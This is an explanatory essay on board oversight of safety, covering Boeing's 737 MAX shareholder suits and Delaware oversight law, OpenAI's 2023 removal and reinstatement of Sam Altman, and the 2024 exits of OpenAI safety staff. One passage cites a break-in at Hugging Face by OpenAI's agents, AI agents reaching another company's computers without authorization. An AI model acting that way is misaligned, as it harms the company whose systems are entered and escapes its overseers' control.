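Boeing had already created the committee and split the two top jobs in 2019, so the settlement partly made existing changes binding.

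In *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges advised directors at other companies to monitor mission critical safety risks and, "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes," to document that they had done so. A company can document its monitoring without becoming any safer.

### Whether the remedy worked

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's Renton factory from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To replace the rivets, workers had to remove four bolts and open the door plug. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. They closed it without putting the bolts back, made no record of removing them, and did no quality inspection.

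Pierson had told Campbell's superiors and then Congress that tired, hurried workers in the same factory would miss inspections and leave paperwork incomplete. The door plug failure shows that the kind of breakdown he feared could endanger passengers, though it does not prove that the aircraft built in 2018 were unsafe.

By then the board was working very differently, as the records in the second suit show.

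| | Before the March 2019 crash | From 2022 to the door plug failure |
|---|---|---|
| Directors responsible for aircraft safety | No committee | A committee of independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular place on the agenda | Discussed at every meeting |
| Employees' safety complaints | No channel to the board | Regular reports on the company's "Speak Up" program |
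| First response to an accident | An optional call after 25 days | A committee meeting within a day |
| Outcome of the shareholders' suit | Claim proceeded; settlement of $237.5 million | Claim dismissed |

The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management was supposed to report significant incidents to the committee or the board within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. Some individual complaints now reached the committee, including an employee's report that workers might have fitted fasteners incorrectly on the wing of another model. The directors also knew that the workforce was inexperienced and that Spirit was delivering defective parts, and in October 2023 they authorized a $100 million investment in Spirit. After the door plug failure, committee members planned to join an inspection of the factory, which took place within two weeks.

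The directors' knowledge had improved much more than conditions on the factory floor. In 2022 and 2023, management reported that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In the 2023 report, management described the problem as "steady" since 2021 and admitted that the remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited Boeing and Spirit and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. It also froze Boeing's planned expansion of MAX production and capped output at 38 aircraft a month, a milder step than the shutdown Pierson had recommended in 2018. The NTSB blamed "systemic nonconformance issues" in its final report.

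An expert panel that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes reached a similar view of the company's culture. The panel began work in 2023 and published its report in February 2024, but did not investigate the door plug. It interviewed more than 250 people and found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety. Many employees were unsure which of several reporting channels to use or what would happen to a report. Boeing had reorganized the supervision of engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The panel thought this had made retaliation against them harder but not impossible, since managers could still affect their pay. Boeing said it had taken important steps and had more work to do. In December 2023, the safety committee had learned that Speak Up reports had fallen that year. The drop could mean that there were fewer problems or that fewer people trusted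 the program, and the directors could not determine which from the count alone.

### Why the second suit failed

The new shareholders' suit accused the directors of ignoring dozens of warnings. Zurn, who had joined the Delaware Supreme Court but was sitting in her old court for the case, dismissed it on August 13, 2026. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm defended the directors, note that she dismissed the whole suit with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot file the claim again.

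The shareholders had filled 95 pages with extracts from reports to the board. Zurn replied that those reports mostly showed the system working, and quoted the defense's line that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." If every report could later become evidence of bad faith, executives would have good reason to send fewer. But a board can now point to the number of reports it read as proof that it tried to oversee the company.

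Much of the decision depends on a distinction between business risk and legal risk. Directors may decide how much business risk to accept, such as the risk of an inexperienced workforce, but they may not let the company break the law. Zurn treated production targets as a business risk because the shareholders had not shown that the targets were illegal, and management had delayed them when problems arose. In December 2022, for example, management marked staffing, quality, supplies and factory health as yellow or red risks and pushed back the planned increase in output by months.

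The false certifications were harder to treat as a business matter, because they involved compliance with manufacturing rules. But Zurn found that management had investigated the causes, retrained workers and kept the directors informed, which she took to mean that the company was trying to fix the problem. A stricter judge might have asked how many years without improvement a board should tolerate. No one had shown that other warnings, such as those about tools and debris left in aircraft, were connected to the missing bolts.

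FAA rules required workers to record the removal of parts, and a missing record was central to the door plug failure. The board's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA. In a later plea agreement, Boeing and the prosecutors stated that the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removals. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what any of the notices were about. The board had heard of the FAA's complaints without the detail that might have led a director to ask the right question.

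Zurn also set aside several accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, because the shareholders had not claimed that the directors knew of them or had acted in bad faith by failing to create a system for reporting them to the board. A warning that never reaches the board is therefore generally not evidence that the directors ignored it. Directors may be better protected from liability when management withholds bad news, unless the reporting system is a sham.

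A federal judge in Virginia has allowed shareholders to pursue separate claims that Boeing misled investors about safety. A company can owe damages for misleading the public about its safety system even when Delaware's courts find no fault with how the directors ran it.

### Would AI safety count as mission critical?

*Marchand* seems to fit a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI well. Each depends on one kind of product, as Blue Bell did, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI could cause a catastrophe. Directors of either company could hardly call safety a side issue. Either board would look much like Boeing's in 2018 if it had no safety committee, never discussed dangerous capabilities and let executives decide which test results it saw.

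It is less clear whether the duty covers dangers that no law forbids. The closest Delaware case, from 2022, concerned SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but dismissed the suit because the directors had not broken any law or knowingly let the company do so. In his view, how much to spend on stopping criminals was a business decision. He could imagine liability for ignoring a business risk only in an extreme case, and knew of no Delaware decision that had imposed it. The directors of an AI company whose model helped a stranger carry out an attack could make the same defense.

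Legal scholars disagreed about how far directors' oversight duty extends before frontier AI made the question pressing. Roy Shapira, of Reichman University in Israel, wrote in 2022 that the duty can cover social and environmental risks when these are critical to the company's business. Catastrophic AI risk is an obvious candidate under that reasoning. Stephen Bainbridge of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued the same year that *Caremark* was itself a mistake and that courts should not extend it to such risks. Elizabeth Pollman, now at the University of Pennsylvania, had earlier described oversight liability as largely a way to police disobedience to law. The 2026 Boeing ruling is closer to Pollman's account than to Shapira's, because Zurn gave directors wide freedom over risks that were grave but lawful.

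New legislation could matter more than a new legal theory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law as well as a promise. If a safety team tells the directors that the company skipped a test its framework requires, and they knowingly let the release go ahead without it, a shareholder could call that a legal violation rather than a bad business decision. If the team ran the test but considered the result alarming, the directors would probably be free to disagree, provided they discussed it and the framework left the decision to them.

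The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how an incident could change the legal significance of later warnings. Unauthorized access to another company's computers can be a crime, though courts have yet to settle how criminal law treats an agent that acts without human instruction. A first incident might surprise the directors, but if a later report told them that the same weakness was still there, they would find it harder to describe the danger as an ordinary business risk.

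The duty's extension to officers may prove more useful than its application to directors. A chief scientist or head of safety who knowingly withheld evidence of serious lawbreaking could face a claim even if the evidence never reached the board. Shareholders would still need proof of bad faith, and the directors would normally decide whether to bring the case. Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers in 2026 because she found the board capable of considering it fairly.

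These suits also repay only the company's losses, so most of the gap between the company's risk and the public's remains. At best, they push directors to find out about a danger and to avoid knowingly breaking the law.

Delaware's legislature has since made such suits harder to prepare. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect company records, and Shapira attributes much of the revival of oversight claims to this right. Amendments passed in March 2025 limit most inspections to formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received in connection with actions they took. A court can order more if the company lacks basic records such as minutes. Otherwise, a shareholder who wants more must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific documents are essential. The shareholders in the second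 Boeing case had obtained their records before the change.

Minutes may be enough to show that a board never discusses safety, because the subject will be missing from them. They are much less useful for showing that directors ignored a particular warning. Shareholders will usually be unable to obtain a safety researcher's email to an executive, and they may not be able to obtain a paper that the board read but did not act on. They will have to learn of such warnings from regulators, the press or the employees who gave them.

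## OpenAI's directors and the executives' complaints of 2023

In the autumn of 2023, senior staff complained to OpenAI's directors, who acted much faster than Boeing's directors had after the first crash. On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were losing their seats.

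The board had six members. Altman ran the business with Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company, so the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors.

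Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it. Several of the people involved testified under oath before or during the trial in April and May 2026. Other details come only from interviews and press reports.

### How the complaint reached the independent directors

According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. The two had not spoken often that year. Keach Hagey, who reconstructed the events for *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025, reported that Sutskever was guarded on the phone and suggested that Toner talk more to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

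Murati had already raised her criticisms with Altman. According to Hagey, he responded by bringing the head of human resources, Diane Yoon, to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until Murati said she did not plan to take her criticisms to the board. Sutskever later used the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" for his description of meetings that Yoon attended. Inviting the head of human resources could also be an ordinary way to handle a dispute between two executives. Sutskever never asked Yoon for her account.

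After Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying," undermined his executives and set them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. These details are in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy of his sworn October 2025 testimony that a user posted on an internet forum. Sutskever said he wanted the directors to know about Altman's conduct and thought they should dismiss Altman.

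Sutskever sent his memo about Altman only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. An employee with a complaint about a chief executive would normally go to the board's chair, but the chair was Brockman, whom Sutskever had criticized in a second memo. Sending the complaint to the whole board would have shown it to both Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

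Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited because he thought it impossible until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam." The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year for unrelated reasons. Four of the remaining six eventually voted to remove Altman. Four votes would not have been a majority of nine, so the same evidence might not have been enough to remove him a year earlier.

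Reuters reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. At his deposition he had said only that he had considered Altman's removal for that long, and he couldn't remember when the directors asked for the screenshots.

Accounts of the memo's length also differ. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a report in *The New Yorker* that Sutskever compiled roughly 70 pages, drawing on Slack messages and personnel documents. That total covers memos on both Altman and Brockman, while the 52 pages are about Altman alone, so the Brockman memo probably accounts for most of the difference. Sutskever's lawyers have a copy of the Brockman memo but had not handed it over when he gave his deposition.

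### What nobody checked

Sutskever had seen some of Altman's conduct himself. He testified, for example, that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another research leader, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Much of the rest came from Murati. The memo claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, without asking Brockman whether it was true.

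In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and recalled no discussion among the directors about it. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati. By 2025 he regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation."

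Unlike Boeing's directors, who had accepted management's assurances without testing them, OpenAI's directors asked for documents. This was an improvement, but the documents came mainly from one side of the dispute. Secrecy made checking harder, because each extra interview made Altman more likely to hear of the plan. An outside law firm could have interviewed a few witnesses in confidence, or the directors could have put Altman on leave while someone investigated.

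Little evidence suggests that Sutskever and Toner were long-standing allies. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to inappropriate for an OpenAI director, discussed her position with Altman, and at one point supported removing her from the board.

### What the directors said they had not been told

The directors complained mainly that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Daily Journal and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* report testimony about the launch of ChatGPT, and Futurism's *Under Oath* covers Murati's evidence about an internal safety review. Toner described other episodes in a podcast interview in May 2024, and Hagey's article gives more detail about some of them.

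| Subject | What the directors or executives allege | Basis | Reply or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | The board learned of it from social media | Sworn testimony by Toner; former director Zilis testified to the board's "extreme concern" | Later directors called it a research project built on an existing model |
| OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies | Altman did not tell the board that he owned it | Toner's interview; Hagey's article | OpenAI said it had used his name to start quickly and meant the arrangement to be temporary |
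| Earlier safety reviews | Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes | Toner's interview; Hagey's article | The review records are not public |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Altman wrongly said the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety review | Sworn testimony by Murati; Sutskever's memo, second-hand | Sutskever does not know whether the model went through the review |

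ChatGPT is the easiest of these to excuse, because OpenAI did not expect it to become so popular and the underlying model had been available to outside developers for months. A chief executive might reasonably think that a chat interface for an existing model didn't need a board discussion. But Zilis testified that the directors objected to a release "without any semblance of board communication," and Toner said she was used to the board not being informed. If executives alone decide which launches are minor, the directors may learn of an important one only when the public does.

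The directors seem to have learned of other matters by chance. Hagey reported that one of them heard about the startup fund's unusual arrangements at a dinner party. In another case Hagey described, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that after a board meeting of several hours, an employee stopped a director in a hallway to say that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test in the meeting.

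The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a panel of OpenAI and Microsoft staff, not directors, that reviewed models before release. One section of Sutskever's memo was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB," referring to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. Mira Murati's testimony appears to describe the same incident. She testified that Altman incorrectly told her OpenAI's legal team had said a new model could bypass the panel.

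Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the broader claim at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Murati's evidence supports the claim of a false statement, but it doesn't by itself show that the model was released without a review, or that Altman knew the statement was false rather than misunderstanding Kwon. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon. He admitted that he had only thought he knew what had happened, and that he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

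The narrower version should still worry a director, because a board that gets a false answer about whether a model needs a review cannot oversee safety, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. Altman learned of his removal minutes before it took effect. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. An internal message then told staff that Altman's removal was not a response to "malfeasance," which made the real reason even harder to guess.

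According to Hagey, the directors stayed silent partly because they felt they couldn't reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. They had appointed her interim chief executive and were counting on her to calm the staff, but she joined other executives in demanding an explanation and then in seeking Altman's return. To protect her as a source, the directors withheld much of the evidence that might have persuaded employees. Altman and Brockman didn't face this constraint, and McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

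Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. At a meeting afterward, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A nonprofit set up to make AI safe could, in principle, have to let its business fail, and Sutskever accepted that this might be right in extreme circumstances. But he thought it was "definitely" not right that weekend. Toner was unlikely to persuade the executives, whose work and savings depended on the company.

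That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it. He remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all, though he wasn't sure whether anyone had argued for it. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board passed over Altman again and appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch.

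Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but had received little notice of the removal. On Monday it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Employees could therefore threaten to quit without risking unemployment, and Microsoft could have ended up with most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company.

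Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Few of the employees who signed the letter have explained why, so nobody can say how much the sale influenced them. Some probably admired Altman or wanted to keep working with their colleagues, and others may have signed because nearly everyone else had. The directors had also given them little reason to support the board.

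Sutskever signed the letter too and publicly apologized for his part in the removal. According to Fortune, he testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He owned OpenAI shares but said at his deposition that he had not worried about losing them. The three independent directors were still a majority of the four remaining directors, so they could legally have refused to give in, but they would then have controlled a company with few employees.

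Under the agreement reached late on November 21, Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. The outgoing directors got Altman to accept an investigation and kept him and Brockman from immediately regaining their board seats. Rosie Campbell, an OpenAI safety employee at the time, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

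### A review without a published report

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale for the investigation and oversaw its work. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

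Altman then rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline might have helped someone like Murati, as long as the people who received the reports did not answer to Altman.

OpenAI has never published a full report. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that WilmerHale had not released a written one, which many employees and executives had expected. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed his account. Outsiders therefore cannot find out whether the lawyers tested the GPT-4 Turbo claim, or what they concluded about Altman's honesty. The summary's conclusion that his conduct did not require his removal is consistent with some of the allegations being true.

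Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers, their successors on the board, rejected their account and defended the review in the same magazine in May 2024. They wrote that both women had given the lawyers ample information, and that the findings ruled out the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They said they had found him forthcoming, and collegial with his management team, in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also defended the launch of ChatGPT as a research project based on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

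This reply deserves some weight, because Taylor and Summers could see documents that the public cannot. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation. But they had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, and a finding that he should be removed would have reopened the crisis. Their good experience of him is also limited evidence of how he treated the earlier board in 2022 and 2023, because a chief executive who has just been removed and reinstated has a strong reason to keep the next board well informed.

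### What the trial added

At the trial, witnesses gave under oath several accounts that had already appeared in the press. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal and described a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley described similar concerns and "repeated crisis events," and told the court, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that McCauley blamed Altman's conduct for a wider culture of lying. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the board was hearing that others had begun to copy his conduct.

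The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that Murati, in recorded testimony to the jury, accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of sometimes deceiving her and others. Sutskever confirmed the central allegations in his memo and said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time."

Questioned by his own lawyer, Altman denied Musk's accusation that he and Brockman had tried to steal a charity, DW reports. He also confirmed that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

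Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards normally work. Molo asked him to assume that Molo's version of the disputed facts was true. On that assumption, Schizer said, a board could not accept a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without review and misled others about it, even if the model later proved safe. He said the same of a chief executive who failed to give the board complete and reliable information. His opinion supports the directors' decision only if Molo's version is right, and Schizer had no role in establishing that. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000. OpenAI's lawyer stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge to say what a nonprofit board must do.

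Most of the witnesses had an interest in the outcome or in how people remember the episode. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. At his deposition, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

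On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

### Safety, candor and preparation

None of the public evidence shows that the directors acted to stop a particular dangerous model. Much of the memo was about broken promises and executives set against each other, and Murati said that safety was not her main concern. Some people nevertheless think the directors acted on a safety warning and were defeated by financial interests, and some of the evidence fits that view. The allegations about safety reviews suggest that directors were losing the ability to judge risk, and McCauley testified that she doubted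 whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher." Financial interests were certainly involved, through the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

The evidence fits better with a dispute over candor and management. The board cited a lack of candor on the first day, and Toner and McCauley repeated that reason under oath more than two years later. WilmerHale also attributed the removal to a loss of trust. Some of the executives' grievances were also personal. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, weeks before the vote. That could have influenced what Sutskever told the directors, though it does not make the screenshots false.

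Taylor and Summers answered the former directors by pointing to the absence of a specific safety concern, but this addresses only part of the directors' complaint. Directors who believe the chief executive misinforms them about safety reviews may be unable to name a dangerous product, because they don't know which of his answers to trust. Whether they should remove him depends on how often he misled them and whether he meant to. OpenAI's directors needed a proper investigation to establish this, but they voted to remove Altman before anyone had conducted one.

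Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. They had no permanent successor ready, had not secured Microsoft's support, and could not explain the decision to employees without exposing a source. Better preparation might not have saved the decision, since Altman would still have had the loyalty of many employees and a large investor willing to hire him. But a written finding from outside lawyers would have given the directors something to publish besides Murati's screenshots, which might have given employees a reason to hesitate before signing.

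## The OpenAI safety staff who left in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the few OpenAI employees who did not sign the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The company dismissed him in April 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned the same month, and Jan Leike, who co-led the team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May. Before they left, Aschenbrenner had sent a warning to directors, Kokotajlo had taken his concerns to Altman, and Leike had argued with the company's leaders.

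### Aschenbrenner's memo to the directors

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 as an early member of the Superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever led. The team looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He described his dismissal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, and most of what the public knows about it comes from him.

In 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its main algorithmic secrets or its model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders read the memo and mostly found it helpful. Some weeks later, he said, OpenAI suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

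By his account, the directors then pressed management about security. Within days, managers let him know they were very unhappy he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning. He recalled someone in HR telling him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He did not say how management learned he had sent the memo, but they could easily have guessed from the directors' sudden questions.

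In the spring of 2024, a lawyer questioned Leopold Aschenbrenner about his views on AI, his loyalty to OpenAI and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI searched his digital records, spoke to some of his colleagues, dismissed him and told employees that he had leaked information. According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment months earlier, after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year horizon.

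OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders. He replied that he had forgotten the recipients' names and that staff often had such conversations.

The main dispute is over whether the memo led to Aschenbrenner's firing. He says the company told him that the warning he had earlier received over the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning." If so, OpenAI would not have fired him had he not gone to the directors, even if it sincerely regarded the later document as a leak. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July 2024, OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of the incident, which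 it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Unless the two sides mean different incidents, one of them has the order of events wrong.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the human resources file and the document itself. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi considers the leak a pretext, because a search of everything Aschenbrenner had written turned up nothing worse, but he cautions that this account is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not always been diplomatic and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him.

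Patel raised the defense that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. That might justify a complaint about manners, but directors are legally responsible for the company, so an employee who sends them a security memo has not leaked it. Boeing's directors had not answered Pierson's letters, whereas Aschenbrenner got the attention of OpenAI's directors and his managers punished him for it.

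### Leike and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, often requires running large models on the same chips that product teams want. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI made the promise because something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and that the company used the promise to recruit staff.

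Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike resigned within days and was much blunter. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his public posts, in which he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." In another post, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months. He did not say whether he had taken the problem to the directors.

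Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had decided not to keep the 20% promise. *Fortune* reported the same in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures to rebut this. The promise left some room for argument, since it set no amount for any single year and more than three of the four years remained. But OpenAI closed the team that May, so it could have kept the promise only by counting safety research done elsewhere in the company.

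According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI moved some of the team's members to other groups. Altman publicly regretted Leike's departure and conceded that OpenAI still had a lot to do. He and Brockman also said in a statement that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities so that the world could prepare.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that the resignations are evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work. OpenAI had the best models to study and plenty of money, so he thinks people who feared AI would not have left otherwise. He finds it implausible that the team had become unnecessary, because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He also considers it irresponsible to close such a team after ten months, even if OpenAI's leaders had sincerely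 come to think the danger was smaller.

Salib overstates what Leike gave up, because Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research. Someone could also believe that safety researchers do better work inside the teams that build the models. That belief would explain closing a separate safety team, but not refusing it the computing power OpenAI had promised.

### Kokotajlo's warning to Altman

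Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, according to a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Most AI researchers give far lower odds of catastrophe.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and money guarding against AI's risks instead of charging ahead with better models. According to Kokotajlo, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Altman was on the board for most of that year, but Kokotajlo has not described taking the warning to the other directors. When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, he emailed his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly."

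Kokotajlo had also seen that the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI and Microsoft's joint review panel, rarely slowed anything down. He said he had heard that Microsoft skipped the panel's approval for the GPT-4 test in India that Hagey later reported, and that the panel did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the panel had approved the first product based on GPT-4. Kokotajlo's information was second-hand, though Hagey's reporting supports it.

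### The exit agreements

Kokotajlo had to decide whether to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained a copy and described it in May 2024. Her report helped explain why so few former employees had criticized the company in public.

The pressure to sign began on an employee's first day. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, its equivalent of shares, which for many were worth more than their salary. The joining papers said that anyone who left would lose their units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. Few recruits worried about this, because a general release usually just waives legal claims against an employer, but the version they received on leaving contained much more.

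| Term | What it meant for someone leaving | What OpenAI did from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | No criticism of OpenAI, for life | Removed it from the standard papers and released most former staff |
| Secrecy | Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it | Told many former staff that it did not intend to enforce the agreement |
| Vested equity | Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all of it | Said that it had never canceled vested units and never would |
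| Dismissal for cause | An employee dismissed for breaching confidentiality could lose vested equity | Withdrew the clause |

Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take money back from employees whose units had vested. Piper wrote, in a passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that the amount at risk was probably worth millions of dollars. Aschenbrenner had no vested equity to lose because OpenAI dismissed him just before his first units vested. It offered him the equity anyway, nearly $1 million, if he signed, and he refused. That was an offer of money for silence, much like the ones other companies make in severance deals.

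The secrecy term also hid why former staff were silent, so a director who heard no complaints from them might have concluded that they had none.

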